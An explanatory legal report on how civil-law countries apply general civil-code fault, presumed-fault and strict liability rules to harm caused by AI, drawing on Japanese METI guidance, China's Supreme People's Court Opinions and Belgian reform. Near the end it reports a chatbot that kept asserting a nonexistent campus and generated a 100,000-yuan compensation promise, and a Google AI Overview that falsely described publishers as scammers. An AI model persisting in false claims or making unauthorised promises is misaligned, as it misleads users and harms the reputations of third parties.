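# How countries without AI liability statutes handle AI harm through their civil codes

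## Which countries rely on general civil codes for AI harm?

A civil code is the statute that sets a country's general private law, covering contracts, property, family, inheritance, and the duty to compensate others for harm. France adopted the best-known one in 1804. Germany's took effect in 1900, Italy's present code dates from 1942, Quebec's from 1994 and China's from 2021. Lawyers call places that work this way civil-law jurisdictions. In common-law jurisdictions, such as England and most of the United States, much of the law on compensation comes from past court decisions. Quebec is a civil-law province in a mostly common-law country.

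Most civil-law countries have no AI liability statute, meaning a law that sets out who must compensate for harm that AI causes. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, or a warehouse robot breaks a visitor's leg, judges apply the same civil code articles they would apply to a newspaper's libel or an injury from a runaway cart. Courts in China, Japan, Germany, France, Belgium and Quebec work this way. Courts in Italy, South Korea, Switzerland and Brazil do too, with important differences described later.

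The old articles can cover AI harm because their drafters wrote them in very general terms. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, unchanged since 1804 except for its number, requires anyone whose fault causes harm to another to repair that harm. The rule does not depend on how the harm came about, and French courts applied the same few articles to harm from steam engines and motor cars.

### How a code makes one person pay another

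A victim who sues under a civil code needs a harm that the law recognises, a causal link between that harm and the defendant, and a legal basis for holding the defendant liable. Harm covers injury, property damage and, in most codes, damage to reputation, privacy or feelings.

To establish causation, South Korean courts require an "adequate" cause, roughly one that would ordinarily lead to such a result, and they can divide a loss between causes. *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile* (Kim, 2025), a report on Korean law for an international meeting of jurists, gives the example of a 1989 Supreme Court case about diseased seed potatoes and a reduced harvest. The court made the seller pay half the loss because the seed accounted for about half of it.

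As for the legal basis, there are three: fault, presumed fault and strict liability.

Under fault liability, the victim must show that the defendant fell short of the care required. If a cyclist knocks down a pedestrian, for example, the pedestrian must prove that the cyclist ran a red light or was careless in some other way. If she can't, she bears her own losses. Lawyers define the elements of fault differently. *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), sets out one common version for Article 709 of the Japanese code, under which the defendant must have been able to foresee the damage, had a duty to avoid it, and broken that duty. A defendant who could not have foreseen the damage is therefore not negligent, however bad the damage was.

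Presumed fault reverses the burden of proof. Suppose a water heater bursts in a Montreal flat and floods the flat below. Under Article 1465 of the Civil Code of Québec, the person in charge of the heater must compensate the neighbour downstairs unless he proves that he took proper care, for instance by producing maintenance records. If nobody ever finds out why the heater burst, the neighbour would lose under ordinary fault liability but has a good chance of winning under presumed fault.

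A single legal system can assign the burden of proving fault in different ways. Kim explains that in South Korea, a party that breaks a contract must prove it was not at fault (Article 390 of the Korean code), while an accident victim must prove that the other party was at fault.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable however careful they were. In France, if a dog bites a postman, its owner is liable even if the dog was on a lead and had never bitten anyone. The defences are few: an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, or the victim's own fault, such as kicking the dog. Liability falls on the dog's keeper, meaning whoever uses, directs and controls it, so a friend who had borrowed the dog for the weekend would be liable instead of the owner. It is hard to say who the keeper of an AI system is, because one firm may build it, another host it and a third use it.

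These rules matter most to people who have no contract with the firm they want to sue. METI describes tort law, which covers accidental and wrongful harm, as the default. It applies whether or not a contract exists, and parties who do have a contract can use the contract to raise, limit or waive liability between themselves. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can negotiate who pays when the software fails, but a passer-by run over by a delivery robot has no such agreement and depends mainly on the civil code for compensation.

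### The provisions in seven codes

Besides the general rule on fault, civil codes have special rules for harm caused by a thing in someone's charge, an animal, an employee at work and, in a few codes, a dangerous activity. The numbers below refer to articles of each civil code.

| Code | Fault | Things | Animals | Employees | Dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1240, 1241 | 1242, first paragraph | 1243 | 1242, fifth paragraph | None |
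| Germany | 823, 826 | Buildings only: 836 to 838 | 833, 834 | 831 | None |
| Italy | 2043 | 2051 | 2052 | 2049 | 2050 |
| Belgium | 6.5, 6.6 | 6.16 (defective things) | 6.17 | 6.14 | None |
| Japan | 709 | 717 (structures on land) | 718 | 715 | None |
| China | 1165 | 1252 to 1258 (buildings and certain objects) | 1245 to 1251 | 1191 | 1236 to 1244 |
| Quebec | 1457 | 1465 | 1466 | 1463 | None |

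"None" means only that the code has no general rule. Special statutes fill some of the gaps, above all for road traffic. German law, for example, makes the keeper of a car strictly liable for injuries it causes, whether a person or a computer was driving. Countries with the same label can also have different rules. Germany and France each have an article on employees, but an employer in Germany can escape liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee properly, which generally isn't a defense in France.

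Older French and Belgian cases may cite provisions that have since been renumbered or replaced. France renumbered its articles in 2016, so earlier judgments on fault cite Article 1382. Belgium's new Book 6 took effect on 1 January 2025 and replaced provisions the country had shared with France since Napoleon's time.

Under China's civil code, judges may apply presumed fault or strict liability only where a statute provides for it (Articles 1165 and 1166), so ordinary fault liability applies to any new kind of harm that the special rules don't cover.

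### What "no AI liability statute" means in practice

Some countries without an AI liability statute have no general AI law, while others have an AI law that does not cover compensation. In a few of these countries, a ministry or high court has published guidance on how existing liability rules apply to AI.

Switzerland clearly belongs to the first group. BAKOM, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, reported in 2025 that the country had no cross-sector legislation specific to AI. The government has since decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and write it into Swiss law. BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page describing the plan, lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, but not compensation, as the main areas for new rules.

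Public consultation on Switzerland's binding AI measures is expected to begin only in spring 2027, according to *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, a Swiss IT Magazine article of 28 October 2026. The general rules will cover only areas that affect fundamental rights. Other changes will follow sector by sector, alongside voluntary codes for industry. Until one of these reforms changes liability rules, a Swiss victim of AI harm sues mainly under the fault-based Article 41 of the Code of Obligations, which is the fifth part of the Swiss Civil Code.

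Brazil has come closer to a general AI law, but its bill has stalled. The Senate passed PL 2338/2023 in 2024. In July 2026, the Brazilian start-up news site Startupi reported that Congress had put off the next vote until after the elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 23 November, after the elections, Leitão wrote in a newspaper column that the bill was still stuck in the Chamber of Deputies, where a group of members sympathetic to the large platforms had organised to delay it (*Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, 2026). Brazilian judges therefore still use the Civil Code of 2002, together with consumer law.

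Canada also seems to belong in this group. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A federal AI law would probably have left Article 1457 of Quebec's civil code unchanged anyway, because compensation for harm is mainly a provincial matter in Canada.

The second group consists of countries that have an AI statute but still rely on other law, often their civil codes, to compensate people harmed by AI. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Firms that break the rules risk fines, which go to the public purse. An injured person can complain to an authority, but to get money they need a claim under another law, in practice often the French, German, Italian or Belgian civil code. The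 European Commission proposed a directive to ease such claims but later withdrew it. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in general, including software and AI.

Most national laws that put the AI Act into effect decide which authority supervises AI firms and leave the civil code unchanged. One example is the German government's implementing bill, which parliament was scheduled to debate on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). Italy is a partial exception. Its Law 132 of 2025 allows the government to issue decrees that adjust, among other things, who must prove what in claims for AI damage, so Italy's code may be the first of the seven in the table to acquire an AI-specific supplement.

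Japan has so far chosen not to enact an AI liability statute. Its Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, which parliament passed in May 2025, is softer than the EU's AI law. It gives the national government a coordinating role and sets out responsibilities for the parties involved. According to METI's guidance, Japan will handle AI risks with existing law and non-binding guidelines, and will consider new legal rules only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to deal with voluntarily. METI therefore concludes that the existing rules on civil liability will play a "key role" when AI causes damage.

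South Korea has a framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, and its position on compensation was the same when Kim described it in June 2025: the Civil Code and the product liability statute apply, and no law deals specifically with AI liability. Members of the National Assembly had, however, put forward two bills. One of them, from the politician Ahn Cheol-soo, gives a good idea of what an AI liability statute can look like. A business that runs high-risk AI, breaches its duties under the bill and causes damage to users would have to compensate them unless it proved one of five things:

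- the high-risk AI did not cause the damage;
- the business had not supplied any product or service that used high-risk AI;
- the business was not at fault;
- the state of science at the time could not have revealed the defect;
- the defect arose because the business followed the legal standards then in force.

This is close to presumed fault, with some defences borrowed from product liability. A Korean accident victim who sues under the ordinary fault rule is in a much weaker position.

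The third group is Japan and China, where public bodies have tried to make up for the lack of a statute by explaining how existing law applies. Japan's METI published its guidance in April 2026, partly because some in industry had complained that the lack of court decisions and of an agreed reading of the law was discouraging firms from developing and adopting AI. The guidance works through fictional cases and creates no new rules. METI acknowledges that the courts make the final decision and may not adopt its views.

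China has rules for particular AI services, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, but no comprehensive AI law. In September 2026 its Supreme People's Court issued Opinions on how judges should decide disputes involving AI, its first policy document devoted to the subject. *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), a page on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, attributes the document to political direction from the top leadership and to judges' need for consistent guidance as AI cases multiplied. The court chose a policy document over a judicial interpretation, which is more formal and lasting, because interpretations take a long time to draft. The drafters consulted lower courts, agencies, industry and scholars, but not the general public. They left out questions the court had not agreed on internally, including whether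 copyright protects AI-generated content.

For a developer, an official interpretation from the country's highest court carries more weight than a ministry's opinion, because lower-court judges answer to that court. Both have less authority than an article in a code and are easier to revise; the Japanese document, for example, has a version number.

### Why AI is hard for these rules

The old rules are hard to apply to AI for three reasons. A system can act without any human decision at the moment of harm, so a court must look for carelessness earlier, in the design, the testing or the choice to use the system. The system's workings are hard to inspect, so a victim may be unable to show what went wrong or why. Several firms usually contribute to one system, and each can blame the others.

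The last of these has been difficult even for the people writing the guidance. METI's study group kept its fictional cases simple and did not discuss cases where the AI developer, service provider and business user are three separate firms, or where the system is built on open-source AI. Both arrangements are common.

Kim raises a further problem, which would remain even if everyone could see exactly what the machine had done. If a self-driving car that drives ten times more carefully than a person still kills someone, Kim doubts that anyone could call this intention or negligence. Under the current fault rule, the victim's family would have to find somebody who had been careless. Kim argues instead for liability without fault, backed by insurance whose premiums would be low because accidents would be rare.

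## When is a developer or user of AI at fault?

In Japan, the family of the person killed by Kim's careful self-driving car would start with METI's test for Article 709, which requires foreseeable damage and a breach of the duty to avoid it. How much care the duty demands depends on the size of the risk, the seriousness of the threatened harm, and the care a reasonable person in the same job or position would take. For example, a coach driver with forty passengers owes more care than someone pushing a wheelbarrow.

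Courts developed the negligence test for human conduct. When a driver hits a cyclist, the judge asks what the driver saw and did in the seconds before. When software is steering, the judge must instead decide what the people who built, bought or ran it should have done differently beforehand. METI thinks this is where AI strains negligence law most, and that harm and causation mostly still fit existing concepts.

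METI's guidance came out of a study group led by Otsuka Tadashi, a law professor at Waseda University, and about a month of public comment on the draft. Under the guidance, whose conduct counts in deciding fault depends on whether a human makes the final decision.

### When a person has the last word

METI uses the term "assistive/supportive AI" for systems that only help a business user decide, so that a human judgment or act comes between the output and any harm. In April 2026 it thought most AI was of this kind. Some systems must be assistive because the software cannot replace a person, because a regulation reserves the final decision for a human, or because the output, such as a generated picture, may infringe someone's rights and so needs human review.

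A user of assistive AI owes the same care as if the AI did not exist, even when following its advice. The guidance gives the fictional example of a haulage firm that plans its deliveries with AI. The developer has explained what the planner does and warned that drivers must check the road themselves. The firm tells its drivers to follow the suggested routes as a rule but trains them to leave a route that looks unsafe. One day, when the schedule is very tight and delays carry penalties, the planner sends a large vehicle down a bad, narrow road. The driver hesitates but carries on and runs off the road, and a customer has to replace the damaged goods.

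METI expects a court to find the driver at fault, because the danger of taking a large vehicle down a narrow road is easy to see and the driver could normally have turned back. The employer would then have to pay under Article 715. Managers who had ordered drivers to always obey the planner might also be at fault. A lawyer who builds a case on precedents that a chatbot invented would probably also be at fault, because checking the output was the lawyer's job.

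The customer could also sue the developer, but METI finds it hard to imagine that claim succeeding. Japanese tort law generally treats another person's independent decision as the direct cause of the harm, which breaks the causal link to anyone earlier in the chain. The guidance relies on a Fukushima District Court judgment of 4 December 2018. A motorist had followed a navigation system onto a narrow road, where trees growing into the carriageway scratched the car. The motorist sued the manufacturers and lost because the court found no causal link between the route guidance and the scratches. The court reasoned that no navigation system can report the current condition of every road in the country, and that the driver on the spot is in the best position to judge whether a road is safe. The screen and the manual both warned users to drive according to actual conditions. The official map also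 marked the road as one for light vehicles, so the system had not chosen a road that was impassable to all cars.

This is one district court's judgment about scratched paint, in a case where the motorist could see the trees. Its reasoning applies easily to the haulage firm, but less well to a person who approves an output she has no practical way of checking. METI allows for this by placing two duties on developers.

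A developer can be at fault for breaching either of two duties. The first is a duty to explain the system's limits, proper use and important risks, as far as these were reasonably foreseeable at the time. In 2002 the Tokyo High Court found that the maker of a blood pump for heart-lung machines had breached such a duty. The second is a duty of design, under which the developer may have to build in protections where users can't easily foresee a specific risk or control the output. The precedent is a 2001 Supreme Court judgment against a company that leased out karaoke machines without checking that its customer had signed or applied for a copyright licence. The duty of design also covers what METI calls a classroom case, in which the seller of a route planner knew that it had a strong tendency to send drivers down dangerous roads.

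*経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026), a note for clients by two Japanese lawyers, summarises the example of a clothing company that runs an advertisement with an AI-generated picture and fails to notice that it closely resembles a nationally famous entertainer. The company is probably negligent, although it meant no harm. The developer of the image generator is unlikely to be liable, but the risk increases if certain prompts reliably produce a celebrity's face, or if the developer keeps offering the service after rights holders have complained.

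### When the software has the last word

METI calls the harder class "dependable/substitutive AI". The developer supplies such a system on the understanding that it will wholly or partly replace human judgment, and the business user relies on its output. No Japanese court has ruled directly on how to judge negligence involving these systems, so the study group drew on two Supreme Court cases about cash machines, which also act without a person making a decision at the time.

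In the earlier case, decided on 19 July 1993, someone without authority had withdrawn money using a genuine bank card and the correct PIN. The bank's terms excluded its liability, and the court upheld them, barring exceptional circumstances such as the bank handling PINs carelessly. A commercially available reader could extract the PIN from the card's magnetic stripe, but the court thought this took enough computer skill that the card was secure enough for the terms to stand. In the later case, decided on 8 April 2003, the court held that a bank is free of negligence only if it took care, in managing the system as a whole, to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. That care included telling depositors clearly that machine withdrawals were available.

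METI concludes from the pair that a court should judge the bank by how it installed and ran the system. For substitutive AI, the business user's duty to make a sound decision each time becomes a duty to build a sound process around the AI and to run it with as little risk as possible. A user who has done both does not have to catch and correct every bad output.

The cash machine analogy helps show where to look for carelessness, but it is less helpful for deciding how much of the loss the victim should bear. Both cases concerned Article 478 of the Japanese code, which deals with payments to the wrong person, and METI concedes that they were not tort cases. A depositor has a contract with the bank and can keep the PIN secret, whereas a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot has agreed to nothing and can do little to protect herself. A cash machine also follows fixed rules, while a trained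 model can go wrong in ways its owner has never seen.

A firm can't qualify for this more lenient regime just by removing its staff from the process. METI's first condition is necessity, and its second is accuracy and safety.

Leaving a decision to AI is necessary when it brings a benefit that would be hard to get with a person involved. For example, there may be too much work for staff, or the task may arise at a time or place that people can't manage alone. If a person could reasonably have checked the output, the firm may be at fault for not having someone do so.

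The standard for an AI system's accuracy and safety is a reasonable person doing the same work. Compliance with regulations or industry safety standards counts in the system's favour, as does widespread use. A user can strengthen its case by testing the system under the user's own working conditions as well as checking the developer's benchmark scores. The AI doesn't have to match a person on its own, as long as human monitors or a second system make up for its weaknesses and the whole process meets the standard. Where a comparison with human work is difficult, METI would count the AI's benefits in its favour if they outweigh the risks, unless the AI might cause serious harm such as death or injury.

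In the main worked example, which Shirane and Yasuda retell, an inspection company uses image-recognition AI with X-ray machines to look for foreign objects in a factory's finished bags. The AI screens the images first and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, which is faster and more accurate than the old human-only process. Very occasionally it misses something, and a box-cutter blade left in a bag injures a consumer. To decide whether the company was negligent, a court would ask whether it sent the right images to people, whether those people were skilled at reviewing them, and whether it checked the model for deterioration and used the errors it found to improve it. If so, the company is not at fault.

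The comparison with human performance is also temporary, because more accurate systems may become the standard once they have spread and society has come to expect them. A firm might then be careless if it bought a worse product when better ones were available, or if its system lost accuracy after installation and nobody checked. The same could happen to a limited extent with assistive AI, since one view in the study group was that using a particularly accurate system may affect the care its user owes. For developers, this means a product that was good enough when a customer installed it can later become a careless choice, even if the product itself hasn't changed.

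Developers of substitutive AI owe the same two kinds of duty as developers of assistive AI, but are held to a higher standard because their customers organise their work around the output. METI would ask whether the developer had reduced errors as far as reasonably feasible, planned safeguards for the bad outputs that would still occur, and kept the system up to date. The developer should also tell customers about outside dangers the system can't handle alone, conditions that raise the risk, and points where a person should step in. According to Shirane and Yasuda, the developer of the X-ray system is unlikely to be liable if the system is as accurate as ordinary human inspection and as the contract promised.

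AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps with little instruction, fit this scheme badly. The guidance covers them only in a supplementary discussion, as systems that may fall into either class. Shirane and Yasuda think responsibility for the more advanced agents will need to be worked out case by case, because so much depends on the technology and the use. For example, if a purchasing agent drafts an order for a manager to approve, fault depends on the manager's judgment, but if it places the order itself, fault depends on the company's process. The same agent may do both, and the company may have no clear record of which orders anyone reviewed.

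### What following official guidelines is worth

Japan also has voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which recommend that firms assess their risks, design a management system to match, and keep revising it. Whether a firm followed them does not settle whether it was negligent, but METI explains that it is relevant evidence on both parts of the negligence test. If a firm assessed its risks as the guidelines recommend and still missed an unusual one, that helps show that the harm was hard to foresee. If it took practical measures in proportion to the risks it did expect, that helps show that it did not breach its duty to avoid harm. It similarly helps a business user to have checked whether the developer is certified under an international standard for AI management, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and then made sure the product suits its own purposes.

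Small firms may find this less reassuring than large ones, because the credit goes to firms that can show their analysis, and a file of risk assessments costs about the same however many customers it covers.

### China's default rule and its list of factors

China's Supreme People's Court did not sort systems into classes in its Opinions of 7 September 2026. It gave judges a default rule and a list of factors. Under Article 3 of the text, which the court published with its own commentary in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), judges must apply ordinary fault liability under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code unless a statute clearly provides for strict liability or presumed fault. To decide whether somebody was at fault, and how seriously, they weigh:

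- the setting in which the AI operates, its degree of autonomy, and how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
- the potential risks and how far they reach;
- the steps that developers and providers took to prevent or reduce harm, and what was technically possible;
- the user's ability to foresee and control the harm that a wrongful act committed with AI might cause.

The default was already in the code. A court in Hangzhou had applied it before the Opinions came out, in a dispute over a chatbot's false answer about a university campus, according to the provincial legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026). The new article matters mostly because it discourages judges from extending strict liability to AI on the ground that AI is new and dangerous. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, reads it this way in *规则转译* (2026), published in the national legal newspaper 法治日报.

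The exceptions are broad, though. Sun points out that AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, comes under product liability. Another exception concerns personal data. Zhu (朱, 2026) argues in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* that when generative AI produces false personal information, the law should presume fault if the defendant is a handler of personal information and otherwise apply the ordinary fault rule.

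Judges are to apply the list in a way that favours innovation. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court explained that heavy liability could discourage innovation while the technology and the industry are still at an early stage. Article 2 of the Opinions calls for an environment that encourages exploration and tolerates failure. In the annual work report of March 2026, the court's president had already praised courts for grasping the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*). Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (央视新闻, 2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold the technology back. In his view, the fault rule answers that worry because a firm that is not at fault does not have to pay.

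Members of the court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, were less lenient toward developers. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报, quotes the view that judges should curb developers' drive for profit and push them to take more responsibility for safety. According to the article, China's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and related industries are expected to exceed 10 trillion by the end of the decade. On those figures, the need to protect a young industry won't justify leniency indefinitely.

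Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* makes a stronger argument for fault, one that applies whatever the industry's age. It holds that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and that fault lets a court look closely at what each party did. This is an advantage when several firms have contributed to one system, but it depends on information that the firms hold and the victim usually doesn't.

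The Opinions also cover open-source software, which METI's study group left out. A developer who supplies code modules free and open source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, may escape liability. Shen's reason is that such a developer earns nothing from the code and can't control what others do with it. The provision is in the Opinions' section on intellectual property, so it is unclear how far it would protect a developer whose code ended up in a machine that injured someone.

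### Belgium writes the factors into its code

Belgium's parliament has put a list of criteria for judging fault into the civil code itself, where it binds judges. Article 6.6 of Book 6 defines fault as breaking a legal rule that requires or forbids particular conduct, or failing to act as a careful and reasonable person would in the same circumstances. In applying this general standard of care, a court may consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the conduct, the cost and effort of preventing the damage, the state of technology and scientific knowledge, and good professional practice, among other criteria. Belgian courts already used most of the listed criteria. The drafters hoped the list would help with new technology, but gave no specific guidance on how to judge a firm that runs a complex AI service.

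Under Belgian law, the defendant must have been able to foresee some damage, but not its exact form or the particular victim. An AI developer could argue that nobody can predict what an opaque, self-adjusting system will do. The victim could answer that anyone who releases a system knowing it to be unpredictable can foresee that it will sooner or later hurt someone. Both arguments fit the text of the law. If courts accepted the victim's argument, the rule would come close to strict liability, because nearly every developer of such a system knows that it will sometimes fail. Cases would then depend on what the developer did about it.

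The cost criterion limits what a court can ask at that stage. Suppose a company sells software that looks for cancer in medical scans, and the software misses a tumour. A second doctor reading every scan might have caught it, but omitting that check was not a fault if it would have cost a great deal and prevented few mistakes. Belgian courts seldom weighed costs against benefits this openly before the new article, which encourages them to do so. The criterion on the state of technology favours a finding of fault when a better tool is affordable and in common use. A Belgian court once held a hospital liable for a child's burns from an outdated heating pad that lacked a proper thermostat.

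Belgium also treats official rules differently from Japan. A firm that breaks a binding rule on how it must behave is at fault for that reason alone, subject to defences. Those rules include the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, once they apply. A firm that obeys every rule can still be at fault, because the general standard of care also applies. Belgium's highest court decided long before AI that a railway company must do more than meet the regulations for unguarded level crossings if due care calls for it.

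Some of the reform helps defendants. The old law also required a subjective element for fault, meaning that the person had acted freely and could judge the consequences. Article 6.6 no longer mentions this element, although some Belgian scholars think it survives in the defences. One defence is force majeure, an event that makes it impossible to comply with the duty. Article 6.7 no longer strictly requires the event to be unforeseeable or unavoidable, but treats these as factors for the court to consider. Someone supervising a self-driving car that suddenly breaks the traffic code could argue that this was force majeure, like a heart attack at the wheel.

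Book 6 also lets a party to a contract bring fault claims against the other party, and directly against the subcontractors that the other party used to perform it, unless a statute or the contract provides otherwise. Belgian law used to bar most of these claims. A company that buys an AI service could therefore sue the firm that its supplier hired to build the model. That firm may rely on the limits in the contracts, but not against claims for physical or psychological injury.

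### When everyone took care

In all three countries, a victim whose only claim is based on fault bears the loss if everybody met the standard of care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human inspectors let five blades through in a million bags and the AI process lets through one, so four fewer people are injured. Under the old process, some of the five could have shown that an inspector overlooked a blade in plain view, and the employer would have paid. But the one person injured under the AI process gets nothing from the inspection company unless she can show that it built or ran the process badly.

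If neither the developer nor the business user of an AI system was careless, a person hurt by a blade left in a bag may still have a claim against the bag's maker, because a bag with a blade in it is a defective product. Someone whose bank account a screening program wrongly blocks has no such claim in Japan, where product liability covers only movable things and so excludes software supplied by itself. If the developer and the business user were both careless and together caused the harm, Article 719 of the Japanese Civil Code lets the victim claim the full amount from either. A finding about, for example, how often somebody retested a model can therefore decide whether the victim can claim the full amount from both parties or from neither.

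One argument for leaving the loss with the victim is that fault law has always done so. A pedestrian injured by a careful driver gets nothing under the ordinary fault rule. Another is that a firm would have less reason to switch to a system safer than people if it had to pay for every error the system made. However, the firm chose the system, profits from it, and can spread the cost through prices or insurance, while the injured person can do none of these things. For roughly these reasons, Kim, writing about the same gap in Korean law, prefers liability without fault backed by insurance. Belgium's code allows for both views, since a finding that prevention would have cost too much rules out fault but not strict liability.

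### How predictable the results are

METI published its guidance largely to make outcomes more predictable, and it probably does so when the facts are simple. The developer of a route planner who has explained its limits can be fairly confident of winning against a third party in Japan. A company that uses substitutive AI can be less confident. It has to predict whether a court will accept that its system was necessary and as good as a person, and that may no longer be the test when the case reaches judgment years after the accident. Shirane and Yasuda conclude that only case law will show how much care the courts demand, and METI accepts that case law takes a long time to develop.

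The Chinese Opinions create no new law, but they carry considerable practical authority, as Zhao notes, and a developer can count on judges to start from fault. What counts as fault is much less certain. The court lists its factors without ranking them, so judges could rule either way on a highly autonomous system with excellent safeguards. Fang (方, 2026), a Hangzhou professor, welcomes the Opinions in the newspaper commentary *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* but finds the standard for fault and the limits of the exemption for open-source models not workable enough. Cheng (程, 2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, approves of tying liability to control but expects individual cases to set the boundaries. The court plans to set some of these itself by publishing reference cases and answering lower judges' questions on an internal platform, which could make rulings consistent sooner than waiting for appeals.

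Making such documents binding would not remove the uncertainty, because judges decide what reasonable care required only after each accident. Belgium's list is part of its civil code, and a developer there still can't tell which reading of foreseeability a court will adopt. Technical standards that set how often a given kind of system may fail would help far more, because a firm could test its system against them before anyone got hurt. METI acknowledges that no clear standard of that kind exists yet for substitutive AI.

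## Who is liable for false statements by AI?

Courts have decided cases about false statements generated by AI systems. Such statements, known as hallucinations, are fluent but have no basis in fact. They may cause a user who relies on them to lose money, or damage the reputation of someone who has never used the system. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, a Chinese court for online disputes, dismissed a user's claim for compensation. Five months later LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop spreading false statements about two publishers.

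### The invented campus

In March 2025 a man surnamed Liang accepted the terms of a general-purpose chatbot app, which the defendant ran on its own language model. On 29 June he asked it about admission to a university, and the answer described a campus that the university does not have. He objected, but the app kept generating answers that confirmed the campus. It also generated a proposed solution under which the user would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its content was wrong. The app generated an acknowledgment of the mistake only after Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website. It then generated a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he sued there for 9,999 yuan.

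Lawyers disagree about when the court ruled. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026. But Song and Wang (2026), in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, cite the court's own post of 29 December 2025 announcing that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side appealed, and an unappealed first-instance judgment in China takes effect only after the time for appealing runs out, so the court must have ruled by December. The later date probably comes from newspaper coverage of the case in January.

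As of February 2026, the court had not published the full text. The most detailed summary is a report by the court system's newspaper, reprinted in 浙江法治报.

Liang's strongest argument relied on the model's promise, because a binding promise would have entitled him to money whether or not anyone was careless. The court held that the promise did not bind anyone. An AI system is not a person in law, so it can't make a declaration of intent, the act by which a person takes on a legal obligation, and it can't be the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to make such an offer, and had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. General opinion and business custom also gave users no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

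These reasons would apply less well to a chatbot that a shop sets up to quote prices or grant refunds. The shop is using the chatbot to convey its offers, so the court's second reason would not apply.

That left tort law, where the court applied the ordinary fault rule because it classed the chatbot as a service and not a product. It gave four reasons for not applying strict liability: a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which to test its quality, its output is not normally highly dangerous in the civil code's sense, the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control that output, and strict liability might hold the industry back.

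The kind of loss Liang claimed also weakened his case. He said he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money on checking the facts and suing. This is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person, property or reputation. The court held that such loss does not by itself show that the defendant acted unlawfully, so the court had to look for a breach of a duty of care.

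It set out three duties. A provider must screen strictly for content the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them immediately when a question touches on major interests. And it must take the industry's usual measures for accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for the same report, calls the first a duty of result, meaning a single prohibited output is enough to put the provider at fault. The accuracy duty requires only reasonable effort.

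The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before generating an answer. The court found no fault. According to Song and Wang, the court would expect more of services in health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he produced no evidence of loss and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about applying. The outcome therefore did not depend on the passage on the three duties, which is guidance for later cases. Song and Wang consider it an open question what safeguards a court would require if a hallucination contributed to a user's death or mental illness, especially where the user was a child or otherwise vulnerable.

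### The publishers and the AI Overview

In January 2026 Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, or "scam", to the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google generates and places above its search results. One version began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overviews listed the supposed tricks, including subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent name changes, and advised customers on what to do.

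Much of this concerned firms that had no connection to the publisher. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business, and it did not mention the publisher.

On 2 February lawyers for the publisher and its subsidiary emailed Google to demand that it stop. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

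The two companies applied for an interim injunction, a provisional order that a German court can grant without a full trial if the evidence makes the claim credible. On 28 May, LG München I granted most of what they asked for (file number 26 O 869/26).

### Why the court treated Google as the author

The claim rested on §§ 1004 and 823(1) of the German Civil Code, read together with the constitutional protection of personality. Section 1004 was written to let property owners stop others from interfering with their property, but courts have long extended it to personality rights, including a company's right to its business reputation. The interferer (*Störer*) must stop even if they were not at fault.

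German law distinguishes between direct and indirect interferers. Someone who paints an insult on a wall interferes directly, while the wall's owner, who could have it cleaned but doesn't, may be an indirect interferer. The distinction matters for search engines because an indirect interferer usually has to act only after a complaint. A search engine operator that merely makes other people's pages findable interferes indirectly. It interferes directly if a sensible average user would think it had adopted the content as its own, though the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about finding this.

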